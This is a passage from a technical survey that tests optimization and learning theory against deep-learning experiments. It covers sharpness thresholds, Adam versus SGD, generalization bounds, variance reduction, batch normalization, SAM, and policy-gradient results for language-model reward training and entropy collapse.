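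The second conflict is about what keeps the sharpness low. Andreyev and Beneventano added random noise to full-batch gradients and found that the sharpness stayed low only if the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which also changes the Hessian at each step. Gaussian noise didn't have this effect. In Liao's formula, only the variance of the noise in one direction matters, so Gaussian noise should lower the sharpness too, though perhaps by too little to notice, since the predicted effect can be small. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of noise matched in variance along the sharpest direction would help settle this.

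Liao's team also measured batch sharpness. With batches of 100, it reached about 183, below both the 2/η threshold of 200 and the ordinary sharpness in the same run. This independent test therefore agrees with the threshold only approximately.

### Testing momentum

Momentum makes a stronger test possible because it changes the sharpness threshold by a large factor. With full batches and a momentum of β, the threshold on a quadratic loss is 2(1 + β)/η, and the 2021 experiments found that the sharpness of networks settles at that value. Momentum therefore allows training in sharper regions when there is no noise.

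Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum has the opposite effect with small batches, where batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η. For η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, this formula gives 40, while the full-batch formula gives 760. An engineer who applied the full-batch formula to small batches would therefore overestimate batch sharpness by a factor of 19.

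The small-batch formula, 2(1 − β)/η, has no fitted constant. Momentum repeats part of each earlier step, so a gradient eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − β) times its size. The formula is the usual threshold, 2/η, with this effective learning rate in place of η. In one comparison, SGD with η = 0.01 and no momentum reached about the same sharpness as SGD with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, although the two runs followed different paths.

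However, Andreyev and colleagues describe the reversal as a surprising observation, and then explain it with a stability analysis. The reversal is better evidence that training adjusts itself to some limit than that anyone knew the limit in advance. They again found that small destabilizing changes during training cause spikes in the loss. But for training with momentum, they call batch sharpness an indicator of instability and have no theorem linking the two.

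The biggest gap is at batch sizes between the two limits that the formulas describe, where batch sharpness depends on batch size in a way that neither formula predicts. Much of practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this range, since "small" means batches of at most 16 on 8,000 images. The experiments with both definitions also come from image classification, mostly with mean squared error. The full-batch idea carries over to mini-batches in that curvature still rises to a limit during training and then stays there. Nobody has yet shown that batch sharpness gives the right limit for a language model trained with AdamW.

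### Full batches as a control experiment

Researchers can also use full-batch training to test which effects depend on noise. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues reported in 2023 that Adam outperforms SGD even when every gradient uses the whole dataset. This result counts against the explanation that Adam outperforms SGD because it copes better with noisy gradients, especially when a few of them are very large. Noise is not necessary for Adam's advantage, though it could still affect its size.

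Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam with SGD on text, images, DNA sequences and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum at each batch size. (This is a different group from the one that proved the 2022 theorem about Adam.) Larger batches consistently favored Adam, which is the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. For a 50-million-parameter language model with a batch size of 1,024, the final training loss was 3.68 with Adam and 4.00 with SGD. With small batches, SGD often did as well or better.

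Two of their results are exceptions to any simple rule. On DNA, a language model did better with Adam at every batch size. On ImageNet21K, a large image collection, ResNet-50 did better with SGD even at a batch size of 65,536. They then changed ResNet-50 one step at a time to see what makes the difference, with the following training losses at a batch size of 1,024:

| Network | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
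| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| with a different normalization (LayerNorm) | 7.73 | 7.16 |
| and smooth GeLU neurons in place of ReLU | 6.28 | 6.31 |
| and depthwise convolutions | 6.07 | 6.79 |

Three changes to the architecture reversed the result on the same data. Rare words can't be the whole explanation either. The DNA model had a vocabulary of only five tokens, nearly all about equally common, and SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher.

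Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on Kovalev's bound. Under this explanation, Adam could do better at every batch size, SGD could do better at every batch size, or the advantage could pass from SGD to Adam as batches grow, depending on constants that they didn't measure for these networks. Their experiments agree with the explanation, but the test isn't very severe because the explanation rules out only a switch from Adam to SGD as batches grow.

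The batch-size experiments also isolate the effect of noise less well than full-batch training does, because the number of training examples stayed fixed. Making the batch 64 times as large therefore reduces the noise but also leaves 1/64 as many steps, and Adam may simply make faster progress early on. When the researchers trained a language model for 80 passes over a small dataset, SGD eventually reached almost zero loss too. A better test would keep the number of steps fixed while increasing the batch size up to the full dataset.

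Central flows suggest one way an optimizer like Adam could gain an advantage without noise. Cohen and colleagues derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When they removed the term that pushes toward lower curvature, the weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. If this mechanism explains the table above, removing the term should slow training much more for the last network in the table than for the version that still favors SGD. The comparison would have to use GeLU neurons throughout, because the flow is unreliable for ReLU.

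## When has a theory failed although its bound was valid or its method worked?

Many of the failures so far came from assuming something that doesn't hold in real training, such as fixed curvature or an alignment that in fact soon disappears. Other failures are harder to interpret. A bound can hold for every network and still rise while the true error falls. An optimizer proven faster on convex problems can be no faster on a deep network. A method can also work well for reasons largely unrelated to the theory behind it.

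### Classical generalization bounds

The best-known bounds that change in the opposite direction from the quantity they limit are generalization bounds. The generalization gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on this gap that holds for nearly all training sets of a given size.

For a single classifier chosen in advance, the gap between training error and expected error on new data is small because averages over large samples are reliable. But training selects a network using the data, so the network may just happen to suit that sample. The classical solution, uniform convergence, is to prove that the gap is small for every network in a class at once. With H possible networks and m training examples, there is a 95% chance that every gap is at most √(ln(40H)/(2m)).

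A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the bound is about 1,900 percentage points, although the quantity it bounds can't exceed 100. Lowering the bound to 10 points would take 1.8 billion images.

Theorists hoped that training reached only simple networks, which would make the class much smaller in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this hope by replacing the labels of the CIFAR-10 images with random ones. A small Inception network of the size above fitted both versions of the training set perfectly. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*,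 fitting the random labels took at most 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones.

The gap was therefore 14 points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same architecture and training method. A bound that depends only on architecture and training method is the same in both cases, so it must allow a gap of at least 90 points. Techniques for preventing overfitting don't explain the difference either. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised the test accuracy on true labels only to 89.05%.

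As with the SGD bound, the theorems remain valid. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) notes that the theorems guarantee a small gap when the class is simple but also allow a small gap when it isn't. The experiments refute only the explanation that these networks generalize because they belong to a simple class.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights. A typical bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers (the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch an input) by the distance the weights have moved from their starting point, then divides by √m. Such a bound could be larger for a network that had memorized random labels than for one that had learned a real pattern.

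Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these bounds change with the training set size, m. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell as m^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, which more than cancelled the division by √m in the bounds. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error to about 30% of its original value but makes the bounds at least 6.6 times as large.

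A bound that moves in the wrong direction as the training set grows is worse than one that is merely loose, because no constant can correct it. If a bound were always 1,000 times the true error, a single measurement would be enough to calibrate it, much as D and G cancel in the predictions about learning-rate schedules. But this bound, calibrated on 4,000 images, would be about 22 times too high at 64,000, and someone who chose the training set with the lowest bound would discard data.

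The older bounds based on the number of parameters are far too large, but they do better on this point because they shrink as 1/√m, close to the measured rate. However, they grow as networks get wider, while the real error often falls. The newer bounds don't always move in the wrong direction. Nagarajan and Kolter report that they behave better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no bound based on uniform convergence can work. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and D coordinates of pure noise. After one pass of gradient descent, a linear classifier has learned the signal but also added up the noise from all m training examples. A positive score means a correct answer. The signal adds 4 to every score, and the memorized noise adds about 32 more on each training example. On a new example, the noise adds a random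 amount, typically of size 32√(m/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times m. New examples therefore score about 4, give or take 1, and the classifier is almost always right.

If we reverse the noise in every training example, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. Reversed noise is as likely as the original noise, so this dataset is just as ordinary. A uniform bound must cover the classifier on this dataset too, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100 points. Restricting the class to classifiers that gradient descent produces doesn't help, because nearly all of them have the same weakness.

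Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network that learned to separate points on two concentric spheres. They don't claim that it occurs in every network, and they leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with weight decay.

### Which measures predict the gap?

A vacuous bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this for 40 quantities, some taken from bounds and others from experiments. The team trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth, batch size and learning rate, and stopped each run at about the same training loss.

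A bound based on spectral norms had a rank correlation of −0.537 with the gap, so it put only 23% of pairs of networks in the right order, and reversing its ranking would have been more accurate. The best measures were based on sharpness, defined here as how small a change to the weights can raise the training error above 10%, rather than as the largest eigenvalue. One of them had a correlation of 0.484 and ordered 74% of pairs correctly.

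A measure can correlate well with the generalization gap without explaining it. For example, doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles a bound based on their norm but doesn't change its predictions. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues use a similar example in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) to argue that norms can be a side effect of the data and the training method. They also object to averaging over many settings, since a measure can do well on average but consistently fail for one kind of change. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the correlation for one of the better sharpness measures had the wrong sign when only the dropout rate varied.

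Dziugaite and colleagues judged 24 measures by their worst performance across different kinds of changes, using more than 1.6 million pairs of runs. For at least one kind of change, each measure mispredicted the effect every time. Most reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, so the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter found is not typical of all measures or settings. The effects of changing width and depth were much harder to predict.

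Judging a theory by its worst case is harsh, because even a good theory may fail outside its proper range. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have limited scope. Their results count against a measure offered as a general explanation, but many of the measures could still be useful to someone who only wants to predict the effect of more data.

### Are newer bounds better?

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that older ideas already explain these results. Instead of counting all possible networks, a theorist can give each one a prior probability P before seeing the data. With 95% probability, every network's gap is then at most

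√((ln(1/P) + ln 20)/(2m))

Networks with a high prior probability have a small bound, no matter how many other networks are possible. One way to choose the prior P is to give higher probability to networks that compress into shorter files. For 50,000 images, a bound of 10 points requires a file of about 180 bytes. Most sets of 50,000 random labels take at least 20,750 bytes to store, so a network that has memorized them can't be compressed below that size, and its bound is more than 100 points. Unlike the classical bounds, this one can be used to distinguish learning from memorization.

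Wilson reports a bound of this general type that limits the test error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He also cites extensions to language models with billions of parameters, where recent bounds get tighter as models grow. Generalization bounds for large networks are therefore no longer all vacuous.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the structure of the data. A different encoding could give the same network a long description. The guarantee still holds, because anyone can measure the size of the compressed file after training, but the objection weakens the explanation, since the bound doesn't show why training found a compressible network.

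A bound's tightness is a poor measure of how much it explains. Testing a finished network on 10,000 new images bounds its true error at about 1.2 points above its test error, with 95% probability. This is tighter than most theoretical bounds, but it doesn't explain why the network works. The compression bounds would gain more support by correctly predicting how the gap between training and test error changes with width, depth and training method.

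### Variance reduction for image classifiers

Some theories of optimization lead to a new algorithm, which makes them easier to test. Variance reduction is meant to remove much of the noise in mini-batch gradients without using the full batch at every step. Its best-known version, SVRG, occasionally saves a snapshot x̃ of the weights and computes the full gradient there. At the current weights x it then uses

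gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)

where gᵢ is the gradient on mini-batch i. If x is close to x̃, the noise in the first two terms nearly cancels. For smooth, strongly convex problems (those with a minimum amount of curvature in every direction), the excess loss then shrinks by a constant factor per pass through the data, much faster than with SGD.

The cancellation depends on the correlation ρ between the two noisy gradients. If they have equal variance, the SVRG step has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of an SGD step. This ratio is 0.2 when ρ is 0.9, 1 when ρ is 0.5, and 2 when ρ is zero. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) estimates that the ratio has to be below one third to make up for the extra computation, so ρ has to be above 0.83.

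They measured the ratio during training on CIFAR-10. On LeNet, a small, older network with 62,000 parameters, SVRG reduced the variance by a factor of two to four. On DenseNet and ResNet-110, which have about 1.5 and 1.7 million parameters, it increased the variance for most of each pass until the learning rate dropped at epoch 150. More frequent snapshots wouldn't have solved the problem, because the variance was already higher than SGD's after 11% of a pass.

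Defazio and Bottou also looked for the cause. They found that the weights moved away from the snapshot much faster in DenseNet than in LeNet, so the snapshot was out of date. The gradient changed by a similar amount per unit of distance in both networks, so a faster change with distance in the larger network was not the cause.

SVRG trained LeNet slightly faster than SGD, but it was a little slower on DenseNet and on ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Turning SVRG on later in training didn't help either. The test was fair because Defazio and Bottou had adapted SVRG to several techniques that break the theorem's assumptions. For example, they used the same random crop of each image at the snapshot and at the current weights, because different crops would have prevented the noise from canceling.

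*A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to repair the method by multiplying the correction by a number below 1 that falls to zero during training. In small networks, the best multiplier was near 1 for logistic regression but only about 0.4 with four layers. This fits the earlier diagnosis, but it also limits the possible benefit. With equal variances, the best multiplier is the correlation ρ and the remaining variance is 1 − ρ² of the original, so a correlation of 0.4 reduces the variance by at most 16%.

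| Training loss on ImageNet | AdamW | With SVRG | With weakened SVRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-F (small) | 3.487 | 3.505 | 3.467 |
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) | 2.817 | 3.309 | 2.806 |
| ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | 2.644 | 3.113 | 2.642 |

The repair prevents the damage, but the remaining gains are tiny for the larger networks. Validation accuracy didn't change for ViT-B and fell by 0.6 points for ConvNeXt-B.

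### Does MARS revive variance reduction?

A newer method avoids old snapshots by comparing each gradient with one from the weights just before the last step. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, replace the usual gradient with

g(xₜ; Bₜ) + s·β/(1 − β)·[g(xₜ; Bₜ) − g(xₜ₋₁; Bₜ)]

where Bₜ is the current mini-batch, β is the momentum and s sets the strength of the correction. With s = 1, this gives an earlier method with a proven advantage on smooth non-convex problems. To reduce the gradient norm to ε, that method needs on the order of ε⁻³ gradient evaluations, compared with ε⁻⁴ for SGD. For ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, that is a million instead of 100 million.

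MARS did well on language models. In a test on the 770-million-parameter GPT-2, it reached a loss of 2.58 after 28 billion tokens, while AdamW needed 50 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists it among the new optimizers that reliably improve on AdamW, and *MARS-M* (2025) reports steady gains from adding the same correction to a version of Muon. The size of the advantage is less certain, since claimed speedups often shrink in later tests. For example, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 for SOAP, below the original claim of 1.4.

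But MARS may not work by reducing variance. Its default version avoids computing two gradients per step by replacing g(xₜ₋₁; Bₜ) with the gradient already computed on the previous batch, g(xₜ₋₁; Bₜ₋₁). The two gradients then come from different data, so their noise can't cancel. This is ordinary momentum with more weight on the newest gradient. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.1, that weight rises from 5% to 14.5%, and if the noise is independent across batches, the variance of the average rises by about 55%.

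Yuan and colleagues found that the exact version was only marginally better than the approximate one. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from something other than canceling noise, perhaps a faster response when the gradient changes. They also show that the momentum in Muon and in another optimizer, Lion, has nearly the same form. The benchmark's finding that MARS benefits from large batches also suggests that canceling noise is not the main source of the gain, because large batches contain less noise to remove. Researchers could check by comparing the two versions at several batch sizes. If canceling noise matters, the exact version's advantage should grow as batches shrink.

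### Batch normalization and covariate shift

Batch normalization is a clearer case of a method that kept working after its explanation failed. For each mini-batch, it shifts and rescales the inputs to a layer's neurons so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned shift and scale. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, removing it from Inception lowered test accuracy from 85.75% to 82.00%.

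Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. They argued that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. On this account, a layer trains faster when it doesn't have to keep adapting to these changes.

In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps training by keeping layer inputs stable. They added random noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The layer inputs became less stable than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained faster than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. Stable inputs therefore can't be the main reason for the benefit.

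Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over longer steps. They supported this with measurements and with theorems about a simplified setting. The noise experiment doesn't confirm their explanation, because it only rules out a competing one. A comparable test would make the loss less smooth while keeping the normalization, and check whether the benefit disappears.

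### Sharpness-aware minimization and its bound

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2020, along with a generalization bound. SAM is meant to find weights for which the loss stays low throughout a small neighborhood. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy.

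SAM's bound limits the test loss by the highest training loss in a neighborhood around the weights, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. The proof starts with the average loss under random changes to the weights, then replaces this average with the maximum, which loosens the bound. If the bound explained SAM's success, training with random changes should work at least as well as SAM.

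Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion pointed this out in 2022 and found that random changes helped much less than worst-case ones. The bound also concerns the loss on the whole training set, so it suggests looking for one worst direction for all the data, but in practice SAM works better when it finds a separate worst direction for each small group of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved for a simple type of network that SAM favors solutions that generalize better, and that using small groups strengthens this effect.

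The correlations that Jiang and colleagues found give some support to the broader idea that flat regions generalize better. But the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)² shows why flatness can't be the whole explanation. The weights u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input, yet the largest curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Wilson accepts this objection to flatness measured by curvature, but argues that flatness is still linked to generalization because flatter solutions are easier to compress.

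### What to reject after each failure

Norm-based bounds are valid upper limits, but they can rise as the error falls, so they are a poor guide to whether more data would help. Defazio and Bottou's results are a good reason not to train a large image classifier with SVRG. But SVRG didn't reduce the gradient noise, so the results don't show that reducing it would be useless. Defazio and Bottou also cite experiments in which larger batches, which do reduce noise, allowed proportionally higher learning rates.

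The experiments on batch normalization and SAM weaken the explanations of why these methods work, but not the evidence that they do, so engineers who already use either one have no reason to stop. But someone who designs a new layer only to keep its inputs stable, or a new optimizer only to minimize SAM's bound, can't use the existing method's success as evidence that the new one will work.

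## Do results proved for tabular policies hold for language models?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model with rewards or human preferences, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. Many theorems about this training assume a tabular policy, which has a separate number for every action in every state. No language model has a policy like this. Some of the theorems' predictions have still held for language models, but others have failed badly.

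### Slow learning from rare answers

Take a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The policy stores a number θₐ, called a logit, for each answer a, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b)

where the sum runs over all answers b. Training tries to raise the average reward, J = Σ π(b)r(b). A small increase in θₐ raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

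∂J/∂θₐ = π(a)[r(a) − J]

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the average reward. An answer's logit rises if its advantage is positive, but the size of the change also depends on π(a), so a good but rare answer gets a tiny update.

Suppose there are only two answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and a bad one with a reward of 0. The gradient for the good answer is about 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.4, the first step raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.0010008. The table shows how many steps the good answer needs to reach a probability of one half.

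| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.01 | about 140 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.001 | about 1,270 steps | 18 steps |

Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a), so each logit changes in proportion to its advantage alone. The exact method is impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row for every weight.

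### An uncontrolled constant in the convergence bound

Policy gradient does reach the best tabular policy in the end. Agarwal and colleagues proved this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), assuming exact gradients and a starting distribution that includes every state. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate. For a single prompt, rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, they showed that

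best reward − J after t steps ≤ 5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. In the example above, c is 0.001, so the bound is vacuous for the first 5 million steps, although the good answer reaches one half after 1,270. The dependence on t is right, since Mei and colleagues also proved that the gap can't shrink faster than 1/t in the long run.

The constant c depends on the whole course of training, so nobody knows it in advance. In another example, three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training comes close to the best policy within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, training takes more than 7,000 steps just to move away from the second-best answer. At the start, the gradient for that answer is about four times as large as the gradient for the best one, so it comes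 to dominate the policy first. By then the average reward is near 0.9, so the best answer's advantage is only 0.1, and its probability is still small.

With many states, the delay can be far worse. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and a uniform starting policy. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to converge grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter. The main states form a chain, and the time to learn the right action in one state is at least about the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If the first state took a million steps and the hidden constants were 1, the third would take at least a billion, the fifth about 3 × 10¹³ and the seventh about 2 × 10²⁰.

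This doesn't contradict the 1/t bound. The version for many states contains the same factor of 1/c², and its other factors are modest in Li's problem, so c must be extremely small there. If those factors were 1, a run of 10²⁰ steps would mean that c is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The 1/t rate alone therefore doesn't show that training is fast, because the unknown constant can allow a delay longer than any possible run.

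Neither theorem predicts how training a language model will go. Li's problem is an artificial worst case, like the ones for simplex and Adam, and pretraining usually gives a model some chance of producing a good answer. But the theorems do give a reason to check, before training, how often the model already succeeds.

### What changes when prompts share weights

A small example shows how strongly shared weights can link two prompts. Let the logit for refusing a request be the inner product of the weights with a vector that represents the request. If the vectors for two requests are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a gradient step that raises the refusal logit by 1 for the first also raises it by 0.8 for the second. If the model refused the second request 10% of the time before the step, it would refuse it about 20% of the time afterward. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect, and for a tabular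 policy it is zero between any two different prompts.

Sharing weights between answers can also remove the guarantee that training eventually finds the best one. Suppose a policy has a single weight w and gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(w), exp(−w) and 1, so raising the probability of A lowers that of B. The rewards are 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If training starts at w = 0.5, A has a probability of 51% and B has 19%. Every gradient step then raises w, and the policy ends up always choosing A. A tabular policy with the same starting probabilities would eventually learn to choose B.

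This example is a log-linear policy, which means its logits are linear functions of shared weights. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that such policies can have exponentially many bad local maxima, so the tabular guarantee can't extend to them without further assumptions. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves convergence for log-linear policies when training also rewards randomness. A transformer is much more complicated than a tabular or log-linear policy.

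### Can an accurate reward model be a bad teacher?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human comparisons to score answers. They then use policy gradient training to raise the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

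The size of the gradient depends on how far apart the scores are. For a tabular policy, the squared length of the gradient is Σπ(a)²[r(a) − J]². This is at most Σπ(a)[r(a) − J]², the variance of the reward over the policy's answers, so the gradient is small when all the likely answers get nearly the same score.

The argument also works with shared weights. For any differentiable policy, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square size of the gradient of log π. Noam Razin and others proved a similar result in 2023. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues extended it from a single moment of training to the time training takes. They showed that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −⅓, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes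 this minimum 10 times longer. The theorem covers any model that generates text token by token with a softmax, but its constant depends on the network's derivatives and the length of the answers, so developers can't use it to determine how low a variance is too low.

Razin and colleagues proved their two more surprising claims only for a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every complete answer. The first is that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The second is that the best reward model depends on the language model. Both proofs require showing that some training run is fast, which is hard when weights are shared.

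They then tested the claims on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers, and made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale. The table shows the true reward, the compressed model and two of the five trained models.

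| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from other answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, so the compressed reward is better evidence, because it lowered the variance while keeping the accuracy at 100%.

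With other language models and four public reward models, the best reward model again depended on which language model was being trained. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised its score the most, but it was inaccurate and didn't lead to the highest true reward. Variance therefore affects how fast training proceeds, and accuracy affects whether training increases the true reward.

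It is less clear that variance matters only through the size of the gradient. GRPO, a common training method, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which should cancel much of the effect. Razin and colleagues used GRPO in some of their experiments with public reward models, but the Pythia comparison used a method without this division. Repeating the Pythia comparison with a higher learning rate for the compressed reward would test whether only gradient size matters, because if so, training on that reward should catch up.

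### Predicting the collapse of entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is 0.69 nats for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 nats if one of the two has a probability of 99%. When developers train models with rewards for correct math or code, entropy often falls to nearly zero. The model then gives much the same answers every time, so it has little chance of finding better ones.

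Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explained the fall with a formula in two steps. If training changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a), then

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where Cov is the covariance over answers drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. They state this for a tabular policy, but for a given text it holds for any softmax, because the logits fully determine the probabilities. The second step does need the table. It replaces Δz(a) with ηπ(a)A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) the advantage, and this ignores every effect of shared weights.

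For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so that H is 0.325, and let η be 1. If the likely token is correct, the formula predicts that H falls to 0.289 after one step, and the exact value is 0.291. If the rare token is correct, the formula predicts that H rises to 0.361, and the exact value is 0.362.

Cui and colleagues compared the formula with a training run of Qwen2.5-7B, and the measured covariance followed a curve very similar to the fall in entropy. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves start high and decline, and because the researchers had to treat each complete answer as one action and divide its log-probability by its length.

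They also fitted a curve for test performance R:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve has a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. It described runs with 11 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in code. The paper acknowledges that other teams found different patterns of entropy with other models or with training data from outside the model, so the law isn't universal. The forecasts also provide little evidence about the covariance formula, because the curve doesn't follow from it and would fit equally well if entropy fell for some other reason.

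Interventions provide a better test. Cui and colleagues designed two, both aimed at tokens with a high covariance. Clip-Cov removes a small random selection of them from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to those with the highest values. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, gives average scores over seven math benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
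|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Entropy was more than 10 times higher under KL-Cov than under GRPO by the time it had leveled off under GRPO. *UloRL* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Leaving out tokens that the model already predicted confidently in correct answers made entropy rise in all three models tested, as the formula implies. A useful control would apply KL-Cov's penalty to the same number of random tokens, to test whether the choice of tokens matters.

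### Other causes of entropy loss

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general formula that allows for shared weights. It includes the inner product between the gradients of log π for every pair of actions. They get a simple covariance rule from it by assuming that the gradients of different actions are orthogonal. This can't be exactly true, because the probability-weighted average of these gradients is always zero, and orthogonal gradients can average to zero only if each one is zero. The simple rule is therefore an approximation, and its error in a large model is unknown.

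Petrenko and colleagues also found a cause of entropy collapse unrelated to advantages. Methods such as GRPO use clipping, which ignores further updates to a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one moves too far from 1, often by more than 20%. Many training libraries round log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing this ratio, which makes it too high on average. Rare tokens with good results then reach the upper limit too early, while tokens with bad results reach the lower limit too late, so entropy falls. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping itself also changes entropy, in opposite directions at the two limits. Cui and colleagues left clipping out when they checked their formula, so their check doesn't show how much of the collapse in an ordinary run comes from advantages.

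*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that existing interventions control entropy unreliably. But *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), which extends the covariance formula, still makes the tabular assumption that the logits for each text can change freely.

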